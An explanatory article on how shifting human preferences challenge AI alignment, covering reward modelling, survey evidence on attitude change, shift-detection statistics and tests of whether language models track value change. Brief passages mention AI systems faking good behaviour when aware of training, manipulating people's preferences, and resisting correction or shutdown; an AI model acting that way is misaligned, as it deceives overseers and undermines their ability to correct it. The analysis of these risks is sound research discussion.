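# Changing human preferences and AI alignment: detecting, forecasting and adapting to large shifts in what people want

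## Why changing preferences are a problem for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend, want or value. For the language models behind chatbots, much of this work happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers collect people's judgments about which answers are better and train the model to produce answers those people would favour. These judgments come from particular people over a particular period, but people's preferences keep changing afterwards, and a model that millions of them consult may contribute to the change. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists changing preferences as one of three difficulties in specifying what an AI system should be aligned with. The other two are deciding which wants should count and finding out what those wants are.

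### Preferences, values and rewards

A preference is a ranking of options. A person prefers one answer to another if she would choose it. A value is a more general standard, such as honesty or fairness, that underlies many preferences and that she can also use to criticise them. Someone who values honesty may still prefer a flattering answer on a bad day. A reward function scores outcomes or answers by how much someone prefers them, turning a ranking into numbers a computer can optimise.

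Most deployed systems are built on the assumption that satisfying people's preferences also respects their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a brief from the Technical University of Munich, collects reasons to doubt this. People's choices can differ from those they would make if they were rational and well informed, and people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. A recorded choice can therefore become outdated even when the person's values haven't changed, and their values can change some time before their choices show it.

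A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person or population wants. A shift is large when it changes which AI behaviour they would choose. Preference drift is a shift that happens gradually.

### How a model learns what people prefer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from pairs. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

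P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, the odds are even. If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as a way to keep learning stable.

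Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula again links the probabilities to the choices.

Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for when a comparison was made. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the formula treats comparisons from 2021 and 2026 as measurements of the same quantity and any conflict between them as chance. Both methods therefore make the static-preference assumption, which is that one unchanging reward function describes what people want.

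Developers fix a language model's picture of what people want in stages. They first finalize the set of comparisons, then (in RLHF) stop training the reward model, and finally release the language model with fixed weights. After release, the model can learn about newer preferences only from what it reads in use, such as a user's instructions or a search result, and the fixed weights still govern how it responds to them. Another round of training can make the picture more recent, but only if someone has collected new judgments.

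### A large shift in the survey record

American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how much the date of preference data can matter. The polling company Gallup has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples, "with the same rights as traditional marriages". Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support at 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026. Figures for the years between come from the full series in Gallup (2025), and the 2026 figure for opposition comes from Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*. The last column of the table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward for recognition minus the reward for non-recognition, treating the poll answers as training comparisons and leaving out people with no opinion.

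| Year (spring poll) | Should be valid | Should not | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 68% | −0.92 |
| 2004 | 42% | 55% | −0.27 |
| 2010 | 44% | 53% | −0.19 |
| 2015 | 60% | 37% | +0.48 |
| 2022 | 71% | 28% | +0.93 |
| 2026 | 65% | 32% | +0.71 |

Reward models fitted separately to the 1996 and 2022 answers would have gaps of almost equal size and opposite sign. If developers pooled equal samples from the two years, the fitted gap would be 0.02, which is close to indifference and matches public opinion in neither year. Opinions about a law differ from judgments of chatbot answers, and an opponent of recognition may still want a neutral account of the subject. The shift matters much more for alignment where an assistant's behaviour depends on the attitude, for example in whether it treats a request to help plan a wedding for two men as ordinary or controversial.

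Shifts of this size are rare. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitudes that the US General Social Survey had measured at least three times over ten years or more. The median attitude moved 5.4 percentage points between its first and last measurement. Support for same-sex marriage moved the most, rising 47.6 points from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, though attitudes to interracial marriage would rank higher if Rosenfeld had dropped neutral answers instead of counting them as non-support. *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (ABC News, 2025) reports 63% support in the survey's latest data.

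The median attitude in Rosenfeld's set changed by 0.24 points a year, so assuming that preferences stay fixed over the life of one model is a fair approximation for most questions of this kind. The assumption fails for a few, and specialists did not predict that same-sex marriage would be one of them. In 2008, when support was at 39% and same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referenda in a row, scholars were still describing the opposition as insurmountable.

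The recent decline is harder to interpret. Gallup's 2025 poll of about 1,000 adults has a sampling margin of ±4 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly ±6, so a fall from 71% to 65% barely exceeds it. The breakdown by party is better evidence, since Republican support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026 while Democratic support stayed at 87%. The sign of the reward gap has changed for Republicans but not for the country as a whole, and a single national reward function would hide that.

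Some movement in polls comes from the measurement. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% support for same-sex marriage when the question followed others on gay rights. In July, without those questions before it, support was 32%. An Economist/YouGov poll in July 2026 found 54% support, with 13% "not sure", compared with Gallup's 65%. That gap is mostly a difference between pollsters, because the Economist/YouGov series has run consistently below others, as Christian Today points out. A person may also answer the same moral question differently on two occasions without having changed her mind.

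### Where real change comes from

Once noise is set aside, four sources of change remain. They matter separately because each makes a different part of a model's training obsolete.

New information changes what a person expects from an option without changing her aims. For example, a patient who wants to live longer stops a treatment when a trial shows that it has no effect. A reward function over outcomes would not need to change. But the reward model in RLHF usually scores answers, so the answer that recommended the treatment keeps its high score until someone collects new comparisons.

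A change of values is more fundamental because it changes the standards people judge by. The General Social Survey also asks whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. Rosenfeld reports that in 2006, 13% of those who answered "always wrong" supported same-sex marriage, compared with 84% of those who answered "not wrong at all". The fall in the "always wrong" share that began after 1991 therefore looks like a change in moral standards, not just in views about a law.

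People can reverse a preference because circumstances have changed the thing they are judging. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, while the war got worse. Rosenfeld's selection rule excluded some questions of this kind, on which opinion moved fast, because he wanted to compare attitudes towards things that had stayed the same.

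Finally, a population's preferences can change even if no individual's do, as older generations die and younger ones replace them. A model trained to reflect the public's preferences would then need updating, while an assistant that serves one user would not.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the shift on same-sex marriage came from individuals changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones. Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds* credits much of the rise in support to the arrival of the Millennial generation. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, separated the two effects in General Social Survey data on attitudes toward same-sex relationships and found that individual change mattered more from 2002 to 2018.

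Repeated surveys of fresh samples can only estimate that split. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, observed individual change directly by asking the same 1,378 Americans identical questions in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Support rose among these people too, and replacement could not have contributed. Between one wave and the next, 16 to 29% of them changed their answer, mostly but not always towards more support. Lee and Mutz then compared each person's answers over time, which removes the influence of any fixed trait, and linked rising support to new contact with gay and lesbian people, declining religiosity and more education. This evidence is strong, but it is observational. It also does not clearly separate new information from changed values. In a Pew survey described in the Los Angeles Times article *Changing views on same-sex marriage is often personal,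 poll finds*, 14% of Americans had changed their minds to support same-sex marriage, and roughly a third of those said it was because they knew someone gay. They may have learned a fact, come to care about something new, or both.

Preferences also change at different speeds. Support for same-sex marriage grew by about 1.8 points a year for nearly three decades, and a developer could keep up with that by retraining at intervals. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% to 66.1% between 1991 and 1993, after rising slowly for almost two decades. Some abrupt changes do not last. Rosenfeld cites Gallup data showing that the share naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and was back below 20% by 1965. A developer who retrained a model at the peak would have treated a temporary spike as a lasting shift.

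An AI system can change preferences through any of the four sources, since a chatbot can supply facts, press a moral view or alter the circumstances in which people choose. This differs from other preference change because the system helps shape the standard by which people judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and gives a hypothetical example in which everyday dealings with AI systems gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. The dynamic-reward MDP represents this feedback mathematically, as a series of decisions in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it.

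### Static and dynamic alignment

The instruction to do what people want has two readings, which require different behaviour once those wants change. Suppose a man arranges for a shop to send his sister her favourite wine every birthday. The shop can keep sending the wine she likes today, or ask each year what she likes now. Under static alignment, the AI system takes the first approach and pursues what people wanted when developers trained it, while under dynamic alignment it takes the second and pursues what people want at present.

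Current training is more likely to produce static alignment than dynamic alignment, because a fixed target is easier to learn. A dynamically aligned system must recognise what people want now, notice when that changes and revise its own subordinate goals. This requires more awareness of its situation, which developers may have reason to restrict, since a system that knows it is in training can more easily fake good behaviour. Testing does not show which kind of system a developer has built, because both behave alike until people's wants change, and preference comparisons gathered over a few months contain little change that could distinguish them.

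Static alignment also has advantages. Auditors can check a system against a fixed target. Nobody can persuade the system to drop a safeguard by claiming that people now want something else, which matters a lot when the most likely motive for removing the safeguard is a bad one. The system also intrudes less on people's privacy, because it does not need to watch them closely to learn what they currently want.

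One argument for dynamic alignment is that the meanings of words can change. People may always want AI systems to avoid harm, yet come to count psychological injury or the suffering of animals as harm. A widely used static system would hold later generations to its makers' standards and might discourage people from questioning them. This would be a form of lock-in, the entrenchment of present values against later legitimate change. A static system may also be harder to correct. While people's wishes match its target, their order to shut down is good evidence that shutting down serves the target, but this is no longer so once their wishes have changed. A dynamically aligned system is meant to pursue people's current wishes, so the order remains good evidence of what it should do. Developers could include obedience to shutdown orders in a static target, but they would have to specify it correctly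 at the start.

Dynamic alignment also makes it hard to decide which present want to serve, since a smoker who wants a cigarette tonight may also want to have quit. Both dynamic and static systems have a motive to interfere with people. A dynamic system does better if people's wants become easy to satisfy, and a static system does better if their wants never change. The Gallup series complicates the most hopeful argument for dynamic alignment, which is that human morality tends to improve and AI should improve with it. A model that followed American opinion up from 27% to 71% would also have followed it part of the way back down. Anyone who thinks one of those changes was a mistake needs some standard besides what people currently want.

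Cai and colleagues give a formal outline of adaptation to evolving values. It contains a hidden state of people's values, a rule by which that state changes, observations that reveal it imperfectly, the actions open to the system, and a utility computed over the whole course of events. A system built on this outline would have four tasks:

- Detect a shift, which means inferring from noisy observations that the hidden state has moved.
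- Anticipate it, by learning the rule of change well enough to say where people's wants are heading. Detection alone comes late if training takes months and the system's decisions have effects for years.
- Judge its legitimacy, that is, whether the change came about in a way that gives the new values authority. The outline has no separate term for this, so the judgment has to enter through the choice of utility.
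- Adapt to it, by changing the behaviour that the shift affects while leaving the rest alone.

Detection and forecasting need to come before adaptation, because adapting without them can leave people worse off than a frozen model would. A system that updates quickly may be responding to a change in the order of survey questions, or to an opinion it produced itself.

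## Telling a real change of preference from noise

An annotator who reverses an earlier judgment may have changed her mind, or her answers may vary from day to day. A developer can only tell these apart by asking her the same question several times, but surveys that collect moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was 1% or less in the larger of the two studies. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, because participants in that study had to confirm each choice and went back to change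 it less than 2% of the time.

### Unstable answers in the kidney-allocation study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version and tested how the instability affects AI models trained on the answers. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed on eight features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

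Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise them. Response stability is the share of a pair's showings in which a participant chose the patient she chose more often overall. It ranges from 0.5 to 1, and response instability is 1 minus stability. Average instability ranged from about 6% to about 20%, and was lowest on the pairs where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. An instability of 20% is worse than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would score only about 34% on average, with whichever patient came up more often counted as her usual choice.

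Model stability compares the rules behind a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to each participant's answers in each session. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 randomly generated pairs, counted how often both picked the same patient, and corrected for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

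If two session models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, stability is 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model with eight features, trained on 60 answers, is imprecise, so two session models would disagree somewhat even if the person's rule never changed. But that imprecision doesn't depend on the time between sessions, so the decline is some evidence that preferences really changed.

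### What lay behind the changed answers

Participants were less stable when a pair was a close call by their own standards, when they considered more features and, to a lesser degree, when they deliberated longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with close calls only weakly supports this, because noise would produce it too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a person with fixed preferences picks the lower-scoring patient more often when the two scores are close.

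How people's rules developed is more informative. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each stability measure and tracked which features they relied on.

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, from a more complex starting rule |
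| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in the rule |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The simplification in the first two groups could mean that people got tired and attended to one thing, or that making many choices helped them work out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the second kind of change and may need to ignore the first, but both produce the same pattern of choices. (A real change may or may not be a legitimate one.) The 153 people in the last group may have judged each case afresh or answered partly at random. They spent less time on each pair than the 55 in the group above, which fits random answering somewhat better.

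Asking people to explain their choices may not show whether a change in preference is real or noise. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the most consistent participants said they weighed more features than their choices reflected.

Unstable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each participant, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. The difference was 5 points when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together, though GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks for every group. A high error rate is not in itself evidence of change, because random answers are hard to predict whether or not anyone's preferences have moved. An error rate that rises over time is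 better evidence. When the networks learned from one session and predicted later ones, error for the last group grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Drift and growing fatigue would both produce that pattern.

None of this shows lasting change. Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and a rule that holds for a week may not last a month. They were also laypeople making decisions about hypothetical patients. Doctors with real patients might be more consistent, or change their minds for reasons that never came up in the study.

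### How many comparisons it takes to detect a shift

A developer who wants to know whether a population has shifted does not need each person to be consistent, because random reversals partly cancel out across many people. They do make a shift harder to see. The simplest method compares two time windows. Suppose that 60% of annotators preferred a cautious answer to a blunt one last year, and 50% do now. The developer accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real one (the test's power). The number of comparisons she needs in each period is

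n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

If 15% of answers are random flips, a true share of 60% shows up as 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%, while 50% stays at 50%. The observed gap shrinks from ten points to seven, so the developer needs about 790 comparisons per period. The table repeats this calculation across the range of instability in the kidney study.

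| True fall in the share | No flips | 6% flips | 15% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 500 | 790 | 1,080 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 1,990 | 3,160 | 4,320 |

These figures assume that every comparison comes from a different person. Ten comparisons from each of 39 annotators carry less information than 385 from separate people, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Recruiting more people also works better than asking the same people again. Taking the majority of three answers would cut a 15% flip rate to about 6%, but that requires 500 people and 1,500 answers per period, instead of 790 people answering once. Repeating questions with a small subset is still worthwhile, because there is no other way to measure the flip rate.

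A change in the flip rate can also look like a change in preferences, because flips pull every share towards 50%. If annotators start to rush and flips rise from 5% to 20%, a true majority of 80% appears to fall from 77% to 68%. But flips that are equally likely in both directions cannot turn a majority into a minority, so a majority that reverses is better evidence of a real shift than one that shrinks.

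### Watching for a shift whose date is unknown

Developers rarely know when a shift will begin. A change-point test compares the data before and after each possible date and selects the date with the largest difference. Testing many dates makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance, so the threshold for a real shift has to be higher, roughly three standard errors instead of two.

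Continuous monitoring has a similar problem. A developer who ran an independent 5% test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nobody's preferences had changed. One remedy is a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running score of how much better the new share fits the answers than the old one. In the example, each vote against the cautious answer adds 0.22, each vote for it subtracts 0.18, and the score never drops below zero. The developer investigates when the score reaches a threshold.

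With a threshold of 5, a false alarm occurs about once in 9,000 comparisons, and the chart takes about 200 comparisons to detect a real fall. Raising the threshold to 7 makes false alarms about seven times rarer but lengthens the delay to about 300 comparisons. These figures assume a sudden fall of the expected size and no random flips. Gradual drift takes longer to detect because the share hardly moves at first. A low threshold makes sense if an alarm only prompts a follow-up survey, and a high one if it triggers retraining.

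### False signals

More data protects a developer against chance, but not against a change in how she collects it. With enough comparisons, even a trivial difference in method will produce a statistically significant "shift".

A change in the mix of annotators can look like a change in preferences. Suppose annotators come from two countries, and 70% of those in the first and 40% of those in the second prefer the cautious answer. If the first country's share of the pool falls from two thirds to one third, overall support drops from 60% to 50%, even though no one has changed their mind. Comparing each group with itself over time, or weighting the groups to a fixed mix, removes this effect if the developer has recorded the relevant characteristic, in this case country.

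How a question is asked can also change the answers. Gallup found a ten-point difference between two question orders. For a chatbot, the instructions to annotators are part of how the question is asked. Telling them to reward "helpfulness" one year and "helpfulness without unnecessary warnings" the next will change their choices even if their preferences are the same. If users start to ask fewer medical questions and more programming questions, overall support for cautious answers can also fall even if it stays the same on each topic.

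One defence is an anchor set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers that annotators judge in every period under the same instructions. The six repeated kidney pairs were a small version of this. Identical wording does not help, though, if what it refers to has changed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey and found the strongest signs of lasting change on confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. The signal came from the one group of respondents who had a new president between their first and second interviews. Such a judgment does need updating when the president changes, but the respondents may have judged both administrations by the same standards.

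### Changing minds or changing generations

The less often people change their minds for good, the more of a population's shift comes from generational replacement. Kiley and Vaisey contrast two accounts of how individuals' views change. Under active updating, each answer builds on the last, so a change persists until something else alters it. Under settled dispositions, a person returns to a fixed baseline after temporary departures.

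Two interviews cannot separate these accounts, but three can. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does. If they are settled, the first two answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimate

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. The weight φ is 0.5 if people are fully settled and rises towards 1 as they update.

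The survey interviewed the same people three times over four years, in overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of these people (129) would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18, less than 1% of the sample, as lasting change. That is probably too low, because the expected 129 already includes some lasting converts. If all the converts and half of the others repeated the new answer, there were about 37 converts. Most of the changed answers were temporary by either estimate.

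A second method, which makes fuller use of all three answers, gave a similar result. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied it to 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Gay rights were an exception. In the 2020 analysis, all six gay rights questions showed updating, which suggests that people are most likely to change their minds on the issues where opinion is moving fastest. The analysis may also miss some large shifts, because a shift of the whole population in one direction changes the constant α but not φ.

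Marijuana legalisation may be an example of this. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and credited the recent rise in support mainly to generational replacement. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, simulated 2,100 possible patterns of individual change and compared them with the answers of 2,148 panel members. In the pattern that matched best, a quarter of people had become substantially more favourable. The raw answers also suggest a shift towards support, since 268 people switched once from opposition to support and only 119 switched once in the other direction. On abortion for any reason, the numbers were 230 and 209, so many people switched but overall support barely changed. Vaisey and Keskintürk conclude that panels can indicate roughly how many people changed and by how much, but can identify which people changed only under very narrow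 conditions.

Longer panels show more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) covers 428 measures from six long-running studies in five countries. People did change persistently over their lives, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers have reached opposing conclusions because they tested whether people change and neglected how much.

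The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example of public opinion shifting almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of people born before 1928 and 25% of the youngest adults. In 2019 only a quarter of the public wanted a ban, although views within each generation had barely changed.

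Generational replacement and change within generations can also offset each other. Between 1973 and 1991, the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with gay sex rose by only 3.5 percentage points. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that replacement added 4.8 points while change within generations subtracted 4.6. These estimates come from a linear model and do not sum to the observed rise. A developer who tracked only the total would have missed both changes.

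Keeping the same annotators for consistency would completely hide generational replacement. Fresh samples reveal it but cannot show whether individuals have also changed their minds, so a developer needs both returning and new annotators. Replacement is also slow. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that it contributed 8.2 points between 2002 and 2018, or about half a point a year. When opinion is evenly split, detecting one year of change at that pace takes about 157,000 comparisons per period, while detecting ten years of change takes about 1,600. Differences between age groups can give earlier warning, but only if young people keep their views as they age, and between 1973 and 1991 many apparently did not.

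The panel evidence suggests that an assistant serving one person should wait before treating a changed answer as a lasting change of preference. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that the change will not be permanent. On most topics, the average of a user's past answers should then predict her next one better than the latest answer alone, which is a reason not to discount old data too quickly. The latest answer deserves more weight where many people are changing their minds, as they were on gay rights. Asking a third time helps to show which case applies, if the wait is long enough. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, caution that change is less likely to appear when interviews are only three months apart.

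## Whether language models know how attitudes have changed

A developer who wants to anticipate preference shifts could ask a language model how people's values will change. Researchers can't score that forecast yet, but they can check whether the model correctly describes changes already on record. If it misrepresents how attitudes changed over the past twenty years, developers have little reason to trust its forecast for the next twenty.

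*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) distinguishes snapshot alignment, a match with a society's values at one date, from change alignment, a match with how those values changed between dates. Most tests of cultural knowledge measure only snapshot alignment, so a model can pass them by giving the same, roughly current answer for every year.

### Asking a model for a survey result

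Researchers usually describe a population to the model and ask how its members would answer a survey question. In one prompt, Daryani and colleagues describe adults living in Argentina in 2017. They ask for the probability that such an adult would choose each point on a ten-point scale of whether homosexuality is justifiable, from "never" to "always". They then compare these ten probabilities with the answers Argentinians gave that year. Repeating the prompt with another year shows how much change in attitudes the model's answers imply.

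Researchers can ask a model directly for the distribution of answers to a survey question, or have it play individual respondents one at a time and count their answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini and 84 questions from a large American political survey. Asking directly for the distribution came closer to the real answers in 77% of 1,680 cases, partly because the simulated individuals agreed with each other far too much.

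Simulated people can also change their answers when asked the same questions twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that, with existing methods on one Qwen model, they switched sides in 15 to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people asked ten days apart. A developer who polled such a panel repeatedly would record changes of opinion even when nothing had happened to cause them. The paper's method reduced the rate to 7%, so better simulation can correct this.

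To score a predicted distribution, researchers need a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many people would have to change their answer, and how far along the scale they would have to move, for the two sets to match. One of its examples is a question to Bangladeshis about whether army rule is a good way to govern the country. The running totals in the table start from the top of the scale.

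| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points, so the average answer moved about three quarters of a step. Dividing by the three steps on the scale gives a distance of 0.25, where 0 would mean identical answers and 1 would mean that everyone had moved from one end to the other. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test based only on the most common answer would have missed the change.

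### Change in national values

The World Values Survey asks national samples the same questions every few years. Daryani and colleagues used the answers to ten of these questions, collected between about 1999 and 2023, to place 40 countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Each country took part three or four times, which gave 134 positions in all.

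The researchers then asked four models the same questions. One version of the prompt named neither country nor year, another named only the country, and a third named both. The researchers averaged ten answers to each question and placed the results on the same map.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the latest surveyed position | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
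| Lag behind the latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Direction agreement (1 = same direction) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Share of the observed change captured | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Fall in agreement after shuffling | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the prompt named only the country, the models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, with errors of 0.15 to 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Without a country name, the error was 0.49 to 0.62 units.

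Daryani and colleagues dated each model's picture of a country by finding the survey round closest to the answer it gave when no year was specified. On average, that round was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one. This lag is weaker evidence of an outdated picture than it seems, because it can't be negative, so random errors in matching answers to rounds lengthen it. Picking one of each country's rounds at random would give a lag of roughly eight years and select the latest round for 30% of countries. Claude's answers were closest to the latest round for 36% of countries, GPT's for 42%, and Gemini's and Qwen's for nearly 60%. At least for Claude, the answers look more like a mix of attitudes from two decades than an accurate account of one earlier year. The latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, so even a model with no lag would be some years behind the present.

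The models mostly moved countries in the right direction, but not far enough. Among the 36 countries that had moved appreciably, median direction agreement was 0.71 to 0.89, where 0 means a right angle to the real change. In the ten countries that followed a clear path, the models captured 45 to 68% of the distance.

Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well on direction by applying that trend to every country. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' answers also reflected when each country changed. They compared each change in a model's answers between two survey rounds with the country's real change over the same years. Then they shuffled the model's changes across periods and repeated the comparison, which should lower agreement if the model has the timing right.

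When each country's steps were shuffled, Gemini's agreement fell from 0.40 to 0.28, so it showed some knowledge of timing, but most of its agreement came from the general trend. The fall was barely distinguishable from zero for Claude and indistinguishable from zero for GPT and Qwen. The test is weak because most countries had only two steps to shuffle. In the 14 countries with three steps, every model except Qwen showed some knowledge of timing.

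Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) reversed direction during the period, so the four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. The models' paths turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey round in seven cases, and also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. Even the seven turns are poor evidence of knowledge, because steps in random directions would produce turns that sharp a third of the time, or about eight times in 24.

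The models also overestimated some small changes. In the four countries that had changed least (Russia, Colombia, Cyprus and the Philippines), the surveys showed a median movement of 0.097 units, while the models showed 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but ChronoCulture provides a much larger test.

### Change question by question

A country's position on a map combines answers to several questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Saha and colleagues tested one question at a time. Their benchmark contains 10,360 pairs, each with one country's answers to one question from an older and a newer year. The 408 questions come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme and cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

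The researchers sorted the pairs by the Wasserstein distance between the two years. They counted a distance of up to 0.03 as stable, because two random samples from an unchanged population can easily differ by that much. For each of six models, they also dropped the quarter of the material on which the model's undated answer was furthest from every survey year, so that general ignorance about a country would not be mistaken for ignorance of change. The ranges in the table run from the lowest model's result to the highest.

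| | Stable (up to 0.03) | Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | Very strong (0.20 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the benchmark | 2,607 | 5,535 | 1,828 | 390 |
| Both predictions within 0.10 of the survey | 54–80% | 44–66% | 23–37% | 10–20% |
| Identical predictions for both years | – | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
| Median share of the change captured | – | 60–95% | 38–50% | 26–40% |
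| Median direction agreement | – | 0.21–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

The last two rows leave out pairs with identical predictions, which show no change and have no direction.

In 80 to 87% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's answers. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15% of those pairs. These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. If average agreement with a statement rose from 50% to 55% and a model predicted 60% and 65%, both predictions would be closer to the newer survey, even though the model had the change exactly right. When a model's two predictions were closer to different years, they matched the correct years two to three times as often as they were reversed, so the models had at least some information about change.

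Comparing the predicted change with the real one avoids this problem, but the results are still poor. The models were better at predicting the direction of larger shifts, though they captured a smaller share of the change. A shift counts as very strong if it is at least 0.20. A model that captures 26 to 40% of a 0.20 shift predicts a change of only 0.05 to 0.08, so its two predictions would make a very strong shift look moderate.

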